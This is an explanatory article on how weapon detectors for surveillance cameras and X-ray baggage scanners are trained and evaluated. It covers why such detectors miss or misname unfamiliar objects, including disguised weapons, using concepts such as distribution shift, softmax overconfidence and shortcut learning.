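# How object detectors fail on unfamiliar and deliberately concealed objects when training data are limited

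## How object detectors are trained and scored

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "handgun" or "bottle", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and security staff use them on surveillance footage and X-ray scans of baggage. To train a detector to find handguns, people draw boxes around the handguns in a few thousand images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its boxes match the drawn ones. The objects a detector can find depend heavily on the contents of its training images. There are few training images of weapons, and some people who carry weapons try to avoid detection.

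### From image to boxes

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector from the widely used YOLO family. The detector might receive a frame from a shop camera of a man at the counter holding a pistol. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that record which visual patterns occur where. The second part, the neck, combines grids of different resolutions so that the features can represent both a pistol a few pixels wide and a person who fills half the frame.

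The last part of the network, the head, predicts candidate boxes from the cells of these grids. Each box gets a score for every class in the training labels and none for anything else. The denser of YOLO26's two heads predicts 8,400 boxes per image. Nearly all of them fall on wall, floor or counter and get scores close to zero, but several fall on the pistol because neighbouring cells respond to the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it strongly. YOLO26's default head does not need this step because it is trained to favour a single box per object, and it outputs at most 300 boxes.

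Finally, the system discards every box that scores below a set value, called the confidence threshold. If the pistol's box scores 0.45, the operator gets an alert at a threshold of 0.4 but sees no sign of the box at a threshold of 0.5.

Other detectors also learn from labelled boxes but find objects differently. Faster R-CNN, an influential detector from 2015, works in two stages. One network proposes regions that probably contain an object, and a second assigns each region a class. DETR-type detectors, which use the transformer architecture, predict a whole set of boxes at once and don't need a separate step to remove duplicates.

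### Training on labelled boxes

During training, the model makes predictions on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. The training procedure first determines which candidate boxes should be treated as detecting an object by measuring their overlap with the hand-drawn boxes. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Two equal squares offset sideways by half their width have an IoU of one third.

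*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) applies IoU to the fixed reference boxes from which its candidates start. A reference box is a positive example if its IoU with some labelled box is above 0.7, or if it is the best match for a labelled box. It is a negative example if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Training ignores the remaining boxes. The training objective, or loss, adds two penalties. The first grows when a positive example gets a low object score or a negative example gets a high one. The second measures how far the predicted box is from the labelled box, and applies only to positive examples. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

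A negative example is a region where nobody drew a box, and each image has many. Faster R-CNN places about 20,000 reference boxes on an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, so Ren and colleagues sampled 256 per image, no more than half of them positive, and used extra negatives when there were too few positives. The second stage samples about three background regions for every region that contains an object, according to *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016).

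During training, anything without a label counts as background, even if it is a weapon. Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) built *CCTV-Gun*, a benchmark for handguns on surveillance cameras, partly from a collection that also had labels for knives and shotguns. They dropped those labels, so training on these frames penalises a detector for drawing a handgun box around a shotgun. This is sensible if the detector only needs to find handguns, but unlabelled objects can also cause misses.

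Developers use the same mechanism on purpose. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, trained a detector with one class, "weapon", on 14,336 images from two public collections. One collection also had labels for phones, banknotes, wallets and cards. They deleted these labels but kept the images, so that the loss would rise whenever the detector marked a hand-held phone as a weapon. They wanted to cut false alarms on objects that people hold much like a pistol.

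Many detectors accept a candidate as positive only if its centre lies inside the labelled box. Jocher and colleagues point out that a tiny object's box may contain no such centre, in which case the object contributes nothing to training despite being labelled. YOLO26 addresses this by enlarging the box for this selection step only. The problem matters for surveillance footage, where a handgun may span only a dozen or so pixels.

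Weapon detectors rarely start from random weights. Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017), in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, estimated that training needs on the order of millions of samples, but they had 3,000 labelled images of pistols. So they took a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and continued its training on pistols. The reasoning is that a network's early layers respond to edges and colours, which matter for almost any visual task, while the later layers adapt to the new task. Dumitru and Spînu started from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, used COCO and ImageNet as starting points even for baggage scans, which look little like photographs.

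Pre-training helps most when training data are scarce. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) found that pre-trained backbone weights significantly improved accuracy on small datasets. They also found that recent detectors did poorly on datasets that differ from COCO because their design choices were tuned to it. Good general pre-training reduces the number of weapon images needed for training, but the detector still needs some source of information about what a particular weapon looks like.

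### Precision, recall and average precision

To score a detector, researchers run it on labelled images and compare its predicted boxes with the labelled ones. A detection usually counts as correct if it names the right class and has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with a labelled object that no other detection has claimed. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds.

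Take a set of images with 10 weapons in them. At some threshold the detector returns 12 boxes, of which 8 are correct and 4 lie where there is no weapon. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67. Recall is 8/10, or 0.80. There are 2 misses and 4 false alarms. A higher threshold removes boxes of both kinds, and the results might run like this:

| Confidence threshold | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall |
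|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall for one class in a single number. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to 1. With only the three points above, a stepwise calculation gives 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.69. Recall above 0.8 adds nothing because the detector misses two weapons at every threshold in the table. A full calculation uses every detection's score as a threshold, but if those two weapons never receive a correct box, AP still cannot exceed 0.8, even with no false positives.

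mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Researchers write mAP50 when an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a correct detection, and mAP50:95 when they average over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Cani and colleagues tested a YOLOv8 detector on OPIXray, a set of baggage scans with knives and scissors, and measured an mAP50 of 0.87 but an mAP50:95 of 0.41. The detector usually found the blade but often drew the box loosely. mAP50 is the more relevant score for a guard who is going to open the bag anyway. On small objects, even an IoU requirement of 0.5 is strict. A square box 16 pixels wide that sits 6 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.45 and fails, whereas the same error on a box 100 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.89.

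An mAP also summarizes performance across many confidence thresholds, while an installed detector has to run at one. Dumitru and Spînu report an mAP50 of 0.943 for their weapon detector, with a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2%, so it misses about one weapon in ten in the test images. Their surveillance system then applies a stricter threshold, keeping only boxes that score at least 0.7, and requires confirmation over several frames before it raises an alert. Both steps suppress false alarms, but they can also discard weapons that the detector found, and they cannot recover those it missed.

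Precision also depends on how common weapons are in the test images. About four in five of Dumitru and Spînu's test images contain one. On a camera watching an ordinary corridor, almost every frame would contain no weapon and could produce only false alarms, so the same detector would have much lower precision.

### Training images and test images

A model can do well on its training images by fitting their accidental details, so researchers hold some images back for testing. They usually split a single collection. OPIXray is split into 80% training images and 20% test images. Dumitru and Spînu used about 70% for training, 15% for validation (monitoring training and choosing settings), and 15% for the final test.

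Testing on held-back images shows whether the detector works on new images of the same sort, since they share the cameras, rooms, weapons and often the people of the training images. If the collection comes from video and is split by frame, near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets. Dumitru and Spînu take the close agreement between their validation and test scores as a sign of good generalisation. The agreement is evidence against overfitting, but both sets come from the same two collections, so it gives little indication of how the detector would perform on a third.

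Yellapragada and colleagues measured how large the difference can be, using two collections of acted scenes and one of real robberies and shootings. They trained five detectors in two ways. Detectors trained on real crime footage reached a handgun AP of 0.43 to 0.57 on held-back frames of that footage, while detectors trained only on the acted scenes reached 0.04 to 0.12 on the real footage. The second test covered the whole crime collection instead of only the held-back frames, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so a score means little unless the test set is named.

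The early detector of Olmos and colleagues shows the same pattern. It found the pistol in all 304 test images that contained one, but its recall fell to between 11% and 60% on seven low-quality video clips, most of them from feature films. It missed pistols that moved fast, lay in the background or appeared in dark, low-contrast frames.

### Camera footage and X-ray scans

A surveillance camera records reflected light, so it can show a weapon only while part of the weapon is in view. In the real crime footage that Yellapragada and colleagues used, frames measure 320 by 240 pixels and the average handgun measures only about 16 pixels. The holder's hand often covers the grip, leaving a thin dark rectangle.

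An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and measures how much of it reaches the far side (Rafiei, Raitoharju and Iosifidis, 2022, *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications*). With a single beam energy, the result is a grey image that mainly reflects density. Baggage scanners commonly use two energies. Materials weaken the two to different degrees, and comparing them gives an estimate of the effective atomic number, which helps to tell metal from plastic or cloth. Software turns these measurements into artificial colours, which indicate an object's material and are unrelated to its visible colour. On the airport scanner in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019), metal appears blue, organic material orange and anything in between green.

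Scanner manufacturers use different colour schemes (*Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection*, 2021), and scanners also differ in resolution and beam angle (*On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, 2021). A detector can therefore receive noticeably different images of the same bag from two machines.

*SIXray* (2019) describes overlap as the greatest difference between X-ray scans and photographs. In a photograph, the nearer object blocks the one behind it, but in a scan both weaken the same beam, so the image shows them on top of each other as if they were transparent. A knife on a laptop keeps its outline, but the laptop's circuit boards and cables show through it and its colour blends with theirs. Some scanners take a second view from another angle. Cani and colleagues report that most scanners in use still produce flat images from a single direction,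 because three-dimensional scanning is slower and much more expensive.

### Why weapon images are scarce

People seldom carry weapons past cameras or through checkpoints, so everyday footage and scans contain few examples. The SIXray dataset holds 1,059,231 scans from subway stations, of which 8,929 (less than 1%) contain prohibited items. These items include wrenches, pliers and scissors as well as guns and knives.

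Researchers who need more examples have to find, stage or render them. According to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), most public handgun datasets show the gun in profile against a plain background, filling the image, a view that surveillance cameras rarely capture. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) drew many of its images from an online database of firearms in films and added a couple of thousand from cameras in a private office. Staging requires actors, weapons and a building, and it tends to produce many images of few situations. For example, one of the staged collections in *CCTV-Gun* supplied 3,294 images from three cameras. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) used a game engine to render scenes with armed characters because such scenes are difficult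 to create in real life. *YouTube-GDD* (2022) acknowledges that gathering real images is slow and hard, but warns of an inevitable gap between rendered scenes and the real world.

Airports and transit operators have millions of scans but release few of them, because the scans reveal what passengers carry and how screening works. Cani and colleagues name sensitivity and copyright among the reasons why large labelled collections are missing. HiXray, one of the larger public sets, consists of 45,364 real scans from an international airport, labelled by the airport's security staff. Its eight classes include phones, laptops, chargers and water, but no guns or knives.

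## What makes an object out of distribution

An object is out of distribution (OOD) for a detector when it differs from the training data in a specified way. A gun is OOD by class for a detector trained only on HiXray's phones, laptops and chargers, because that detector has seen no labelled guns. A gun can also be OOD for a detector trained on thousands of guns if its design, the camera angle or the scanner is new.

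### Training data as a distribution

The formal definition treats each training example as a random draw from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). For a detector, x can be a region of an image and y its label, which is either a class or "background". The training data come from the distribution p_train(x, y), and the data the detector meets in use come from p_use(x, y). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out of distribution (OOD) when p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

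Very different changes satisfy that inequality. To separate them, split the distribution into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The first factor, p(y), gives how often each class occurs. The second, p(x | y), gives the range of appearances within a class.

In label shift, only the class frequencies change. Weapons, for example, are far more common in test collections than in corridor camera footage, but the handguns themselves could look the same in both. The extreme case is a new class, one for which p_train(y) = 0. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the arrival of new classes as semantic shift, which would include knives shown to a detector trained only on handguns.

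A change in p(x | y) means that a known class looks different, as when a detector trained on semi-automatic pistols is shown a revolver. Many papers instead split the distribution into p(x) × p(y | x) and call such a change covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. If p(y | x) changes, the same image gets a different label, which is concept shift, as would happen if new labellers began counting toy guns as handguns.

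### Rare and absent

A detector may miss both rare designs and designs absent from its training images, but these are different problems. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by the training support, the set of all pairs (x, y) with a probability above zero. A design that appears in 2% of the training images is inside the support, while one that appears in none is outside it.

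The standard remedy for rare examples is to give them more weight in the loss. Each image x with label y is weighted by p_use(x, y) / p_train(x, y), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If 2% of the training handguns appear from above and 40% of those encountered in use do, each overhead image gets a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20. If no training handgun appears from above, there are no overhead images to weight. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is then always lower than the true expected loss, because it omits the cases missing from training.

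A model doesn't always fail on a kind of data that was absent from its training set. In one toy experiment, classifiers were trained to separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares, using data from only the two left-hand squares. Weighted training worked on the whole grid in one version of the task and failed completely in another. The method proposed in the same study, which adds the few available examples from the absent region directly to the training data, worked in both.

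The mathematical reason is that the training distribution does not determine p(y | x) outside its support, so any value there is compatible with it (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). For example, if every handgun in a training set has a visible grip, the rules "a dark L-shape is a handgun" and "a dark L-shape with a visible grip is a handgun" fit the training data equally well. They give different answers only when a hand covers the grip, and no training image shows which is right. Which rule the detector learns depends on its architecture, its pre-training and chance.

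In practice, rare objects are harder to distinguish from absent ones. A finite dataset can lack objects that its source produces. If one in 5,000 handgun images from the source shows a certain design, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 55% chance of containing none. Even when a dataset includes a few examples, they may not help much. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes classifiers trained on small photographs, with many images of some classes and few of others. In the models' features, the rare classes overlapped heavily with objects from outside the training classes, while the common classes were well separated from them.

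### Five respects in which an object can be new

Almost every new image differs from every training image in some pixels, so comparing pixels cannot show whether an object is absent from the training data. A useful description has to specify what is new, and for weapon detection, five kinds of difference cover most cases.

| Respect | Weapon example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A knife, for a detector trained on handguns | A fox, for a detector trained on dogs and cats |
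| Design within a class | A revolver, when all training handguns are semi-automatic pistols | A three-wheeled car, when all training cars have four wheels |
| View or occlusion | A handgun pointing at the camera, when the training images show profiles | A bicycle seen from directly above, when the training images come from street level |
| Setting | A handgun in a dark car park, when the training images come from bright offices | A boat on a trailer in a street, when all training boats are afloat |
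| Sensor | A knife on a scanner whose colour scheme is new to the detector | A laptop on the same scanner |

A new class changes p(y), and the other four respects change p(x | y). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, z, for the physical thing that the image measures. A tumour that takes an unusual form is a change in z, while a different hospital scanner changes only how the image records z. By the same reasoning, a new handgun design is a change in the object, but a new view, setting or sensor changes the image of an object that may be familiar.

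Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured several of these respects separately in *OOD-CV-v2*, using ten classes of everyday objects, including cars, chairs and boats. They collected test images in which one factor was unlike the training data and the others were similar. Three people then removed training images that resembled the OOD test images too closely. A Faster R-CNN detector scored an mAP of 0.41 on ordinary test images, 0.35 on unfamiliar shapes, 0.30 on unfamiliar poses and 0.27 in unfamiliar settings. It scored 0.10 under occlusion, but the researchers had pasted people, animals and plants over 40–60% of each object, so these images had lost information as well as being unfamiliar. Each group also consists of different photographs, and some may simply be harder.

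When both the shape and the setting were unfamiliar, the mAP fell by more than the sum of the separate losses. Unfamiliar shapes alone lowered it by 0.06 and unfamiliar settings alone by 0.14. If those losses added up, the mAP with both would have been about 0.21, but it was 0.09.

### The disguised weapon

A disguised weapon is a working weapon made to look like an ordinary object. Security trainers have known about such weapons since the videocassette era. NCJRS Virtual Library's *Disguised Weapons* is the catalogue entry for an undated film on the subject, restricted to criminal justice staff. Such weapons are a hard case for the definition of out of distribution because their label depends on what they do, while the detector receives only their appearance.

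A gun disguised as another object can be seen as belonging to a new class. People who label handgun datasets usually work from the images alone, so in practice "handgun" means "thing that looks like a handgun". A disguised gun has few or none of the visible features that the detector has learned to associate with that label. Training the detector to find it would take new examples, just as training it to find knives would.

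On the other reading, the object belongs to a known class but has a new appearance. A checkpoint operator wants to find weapons, and this object is a weapon. Putting it in a separate class would also overstate the detector's performance, because a miss would fall outside the task instead of lowering recall.

Whether an object belongs to a new class or is an unfamiliar-looking member of a known class depends on the labelling scheme. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. If the classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the cat belongs to a new class. But the same training images could have been labelled "animal" and "vehicle", which would make the cat an unfamiliar-looking animal, even though the image and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

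For weapons, the labelling scheme also changes the measured recall. For example, a test set might contain 90 ordinary handguns and 10 disguised ones, and a detector might find 85 of the ordinary ones and none of the disguised ones. If the labels record what each object does, recall is 85/100, or 0.85. If the labellers judged by eye, they marked the disguised guns as everyday objects, so the ten misses count as correct and recall is 85/90, or 0.94.

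Castro and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of label by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A doctor who grades a photograph of a mole as "suspicious" might grade an edited photograph differently, but the result of a biopsy would stay the same. A dataset can record disguised weapons as weapons only if its labels, like the biopsy result, don't depend on the image, which requires someone who knows what each object was.

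A disguise that makes an object's image indistinguishable from that of an ordinary object fits neither reading well. Its appearance is in distribution, because the region x lies inside the training support, among thousands of harmless examples. Only p(y | x) has changed, because a few such objects are now weapons. Scores that flag unusual images therefore struggle with disguise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more general objection, arguing that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise unknown ones. Disguise also depends on the sensor, however, and the same object may look ordinary on camera but strange in an X-ray scan.

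### A rifle and a familiar gun in a familiar bag

Whether a detector trained on pistols should detect a rifle also depends on how the training class is defined. If the class is "pistol", the rifle belongs to a new class, so the detector is right to ignore it, and a box marked "pistol" would be a false alarm. If the class is "firearm" but the training images happen to show only pistols, the rifle is a new design within a known class, and ignoring it is a miss. Fang and colleagues mention that biased data collection commonly leaves some subclasses of a class out of the training data, as in this second case.

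The unlabelled shotguns in *CCTV-Gun* are part of the training data as background, so a shotgun is in distribution for a detector that has learned to ignore it. A detector can miss an object because it was unlabelled in the training data or because it was absent from them, but adding more images of the same kind would help only with the absent object.

The other case is a gun of a familiar design in a bag with familiar contents, where the training data contain both but never together. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is OOD because the combination has no training examples, but so are most bags. Twenty handgun designs, twelve orientations and a hundred typical sets of bag contents make 24,000 combinations, more than twice the number of SIXray scans that contain any prohibited item. If every unseen combination counts as OOD, the term no longer distinguishes difficult bags from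 easy ones.

A more useful question is whether the combination changes how the gun looks. A gun that lies clear of everything else looks much as it did in training, but one that overlaps a laptop can create a pattern of colours and edges that neither object produces alone. This is novelty in occlusion, even though both objects are familiar. The first case is easier, but the detector may still miss the gun. Detectors also seem to use an object's surroundings, since performance dropped in unfamiliar settings in Zhao and colleagues' results. Their combined tests do not show how detectors handle new combinations of familiar objects, because they paired factors that were each unfamiliar on their own.

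### Near and far novelty

Objects can be out of distribution (OOD) to different degrees. A revolver, for example, differs less from a semi-automatic pistol than a crossbow does. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding whether an image is OOD to the paradox of the heap, in which grains of sand are removed one at a time and no single removal marks the point where the heap stops being a heap. Some benchmarks count "African bush elephant" as a novel class for a model trained on "African elephant". Long and colleagues propose measuring the degree of difference instead of sorting images into OOD and not OOD.

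Their method starts from the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They split these features into one part for what the image shows and another for how it looks, such as its style or quality. For each part they measure the distance from a test image to the closest training image:

D(test image) = minimum over all training images of distance(test image, training image)

Each image gets two distances, and they sort the test images into eight levels of each. Near novelty means a small distance, and far novelty means a large one. Most of the methods they tested for flagging OOD images did much better when the content was far from the training classes than when it was near. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar grading to object detectors. For a detector trained on dogs and horses, foxes and zebras are near novelties.

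To call an object far from the training data, we also need to specify in what respect it differs. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes visual similarity from similarity of meaning. A violin and a viola are different instruments, but people can hardly tell them apart in photographs. A toy pistol looks like a real one but has a very different function. A disguised weapon looks little like other weapons, even though it has a similar function.

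The theory of Chen and Xia shows why both kinds of distance matter. They match the examples met in use with training examples, choosing the matching that keeps the pairs close together overall, and derive an upper limit on the error:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + a × (distance between paired inputs) + b × (disagreement between their labels)

The constant a is large if a small change in the input can change the model's output a lot, and b reflects how strongly the loss depends on the label. An unfamiliar handgun design mainly raises the distance term. A well-disguised weapon looks much like a harmless object in the training data, so the distance term stays small, but the two objects have different labels, so the disagreement term rises. The formula gives only an upper bound, so a detector may still perform well on an object far from the training data. The bound also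 depends on the features used to measure distance.

### Whether the term explains anything

Any two sets of images differ in some way, so when a detector misses a gun, someone can always find some way in which that gun was unlike the training data, such as the lighting, the angle or the colour of the bag, and call it out of distribution (OOD). Because this can be said of every miss, it does not explain any of them. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) makes a related criticism of the standard definition, which requires only a difference in distribution. It warns that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the label alone does not specify what changed.

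*ImageNet-OOD* describes a line of research that counts an image as in distribution if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not. This may be a reasonable target for a warning system, but it is circular as an explanation. If a detector misses a gun, the gun is OOD by definition, so calling it OOD does not explain the miss.

Calling an object out of distribution (OOD) predicts almost nothing about a detector unless researchers specify, before the test, the training data and how the object differs from them. For example, a testable prediction is that a detector trained on profile views of guns will have lower recall on guns that point at the camera, and about the same recall on profile views in new rooms. Farquhar and Gal ask for something similar and provide a template for stating the scope of the shift studied. Which differences matter also depends on the system's job. *Generalized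 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that most image classifiers should keep working when only the style of the images changes, whereas a high-risk medical system may have to reject any image that departs from its training data.

Saying how an object differs from the training data also commits the researcher to a claim about what stayed the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable as the most common mistake. For example, comparing scans from two airports doesn't isolate the effect of a new sensor, because the passengers and their luggage also differ. Putting the same bags through both machines would isolate it.

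Nobody can list in advance every way an object might differ from the training data. In *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis*, which includes tests on security X-rays, Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues (2024) observe that one can set bounds on what is normal in a scene but not on what might be abnormal. A cause found only after the detector misses an object is still worth stating as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by collecting new images that differ from the training data only in that respect. If the detector finds the guns in those images as reliably as before, the hypothesis was wrong.

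## Why detectors ignore or misname unfamiliar objects

An object detector can fail on an unfamiliar object by drawing no box around it, or by drawing a box with the label of a known class. For example, a detector trained on handguns and knives might miss a crossbow or label it "handgun". The wrong label does less harm than a miss here, because a guard would still check the crossbow. The same label on a cordless drill would be a false alarm. If the detector also had harmless classes and labeled the crossbow "umbrella", the effect would be much the same as a miss.

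### Unfamiliar objects as background

Training treats every region without a label as background, so a detector learns to give low scores to whatever appears in those regions. An unfamiliar object with few of the features that distinguish the known classes gets a low score for every class. Its boxes fall below the confidence threshold, and the detector reports nothing, as it would for empty background.

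Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, point out that no dataset can contain examples of everything a detector should reject. A detector learns from its training images to reject grass, trees and sky, but not every kind of object it may encounter, so it will probably give an unfamiliar object a low score, but may not.

The network can also lose the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar object from known ones. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) argue in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that layers built only for the known classes need not preserve this information. They measured the distance between each detected object's features and those of the known classes at different depths of a Faster R-CNN and a DETR-type detector. The distances separated known from unknown objects best at the end of the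 backbone, and the separation weakened quickly in later layers.

Sometimes a detector produces a good box around an unfamiliar object and then discards it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced unfamiliar objects through a detector with one output per known class and one for "not known", which covers both unfamiliar objects and background. The detector keeps a limited number of its highest-scoring boxes per image. For 61% of the unfamiliar objects, it produced a well-placed box correctly labelled "not known" but dropped it because patches of background scored higher. Ordinary detectors have no "not known" output and rank boxes by their scores for the known classes alone, so they keep a box around an unfamiliar object only if the object resembles one of those classes.

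### A forced choice among known classes

The second stage of Faster R-CNN computes a raw score z for each known class and one for background. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, including background)

Suppose the classes are handgun, knife and background, and the detector meets two objects that were absent from its training images:

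| Object | Raw scores (handgun, knife, background) | Probabilities (handgun, knife, background) |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless drill | 4.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 |
| Crossbow | 0.5, 0.2, 3.0 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.87 |

For the drill, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 64.7. Its handgun score is therefore 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels the drill a handgun and ignores the crossbow.

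Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If the drill's scores were −1, −4 and −3 instead, each 5 points lower, the probabilities would be the same, because the factor exp(−5) cancels. Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce the same confidence as strong evidence for one. A confidence of 0.84 means that the region fits "handgun" much better than "knife" or "background", but it is little evidence of how well the region fits "handgun" in absolute terms.

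This calculation includes background, but a detector can keep a box even when background has the highest probability. Dhamija and colleagues note that detectors of this type compare each class's probability with the threshold separately, because background often scores higher than the correct class even on familiar objects. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector labels a region with 0.55 for background and 0.40 for handgun as a handgun.

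Other detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family, score each class independently, so all the scores can be low at once and the detector doesn't have to choose a class. Yet Dhamija and colleagues report that these detectors also give unfamiliar objects known labels with high confidence. This happens because training only places a boundary between the examples of a class and everything else in the training images, and the region on the class's side of the boundary extends without limit. For example, if a single feature is near 5 for the training handguns and near 1 for everything else, a classifier with the raw score z = 2 × (feature − 3) and the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)) gives a typical handgun 0.98. An unfamiliar object with a feature value of 9 gets more than 0.999, although it is further from the training handguns than a borderline object with a value of 3.

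Published examples mostly involve animals. Dhamija and colleagues show a picture with an elephant in which a Faster R-CNN detected a "cow" with a confidence score of 0.96 and a "horse" with a score of 0.93. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 everyday classes that include cows and horses but not elephants. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a giraffe was labelled a horse with a score of 0.96. These labels are reasonable if "elephant" and "giraffe" are unavailable, but the scores don't indicate that anything is wrong.

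### Shortcut learning

Training favours any feature that predicts the labels in the training images, even if it has nothing to do with what makes an object a weapon. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that works in its training data but fails elsewhere.

Suppose a set of camera images shows 1,000 handguns, 900 of them in an outstretched hand. Another 100 outstretched hands hold something else. The rule "mark whatever is in an outstretched hand" would find 90% of the handguns with 90% precision, without using any feature of the gun. An ordinary test on held-back images would not reveal the problem. The rule would produce constant false alarms in a station where people hold out phones and tickets, and it would miss a handgun lying on a table. A real detector probably combines such a cue with the gun's outline, so losing the cue would lower the confidence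 score but not always cause a miss.

Detectors can also use outline as a shortcut, which can cause errors because drills, hair dryers and metal brackets share a handgun's L-shape. The setting may be another shortcut. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that recognition models use context and background, and Dhamija and colleagues give an example of a detector labelling a stretch of plain background "train" with a score of 0.86.

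Weapon detectors can also mistake other objects for guns. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* describes a classifier that checks image crops after a detector has marked them as possible guns. The classifier was trained on 51,000 gun images and 94,000 others. On a test set of 998 gun images and 980 others, the largest version had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96.0%, so it missed about 3 guns and accepted about 40 objects that were not guns. The paper attributes the remaining errors to very hard cases and calls the problem unsolved. Many of its non-gun images came from earlier false alarms on deployed cameras, which makes them harder to classify than a random sample. The errors are consistent with the classifier relying on an object's outline or on how people hold it, but the paper did not test which cue was responsible.

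Cues from outside the object can be useful. The 2020 handgun detector combines the weapon's appearance with the holder's posture by design, which makes sense when the gun covers only a few pixels. Posture is less helpful where people often adopt the same posture without a gun. Filming the same gun in the same room, first in someone's hand and then on a table, would show how heavily a detector relies on the hand.

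### How often each failure occurs

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first test protocol for open-set detection, in which the test images also contain objects of unknown classes. Their metric, wilderness impact, compares a detector's precision on images of known classes with its precision once unknown objects are added:

wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects / precision with unknown objects) − 1

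If precision falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when unknown objects are added to the test set, wilderness impact is 0.2. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) notes that a detector gets the best possible score on this metric by treating every unknown object as background. The metric therefore measures misnaming but not whether a detector ignores objects.

A benchmark introduced in 2022 had a similar gap. Researchers trained detectors on PASCAL VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and ran them on images from COCO and OpenImages. These images were supposed to contain no object of a training class, so every box a detector drew on them counted as an error. The benchmark then measured how well an added score separated these boxes from boxes on known objects.

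Montoya and colleagues, who built *FindMeIfYouCan* to replace this benchmark, found that its images contained known classes. People appeared in 106 of them and dining tables in 142, so some of the supposed errors were correct detections. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in commonly used test sets of this kind belong to known classes. The benchmark's metrics also ignored images in which the detector drew no boxes, which is a more serious fault for safety. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew none on 59% of the OpenImages pictures. Lee and colleagues add that the known and unknown objects come from different collections, so a score could separate them by photographic style without using the object.

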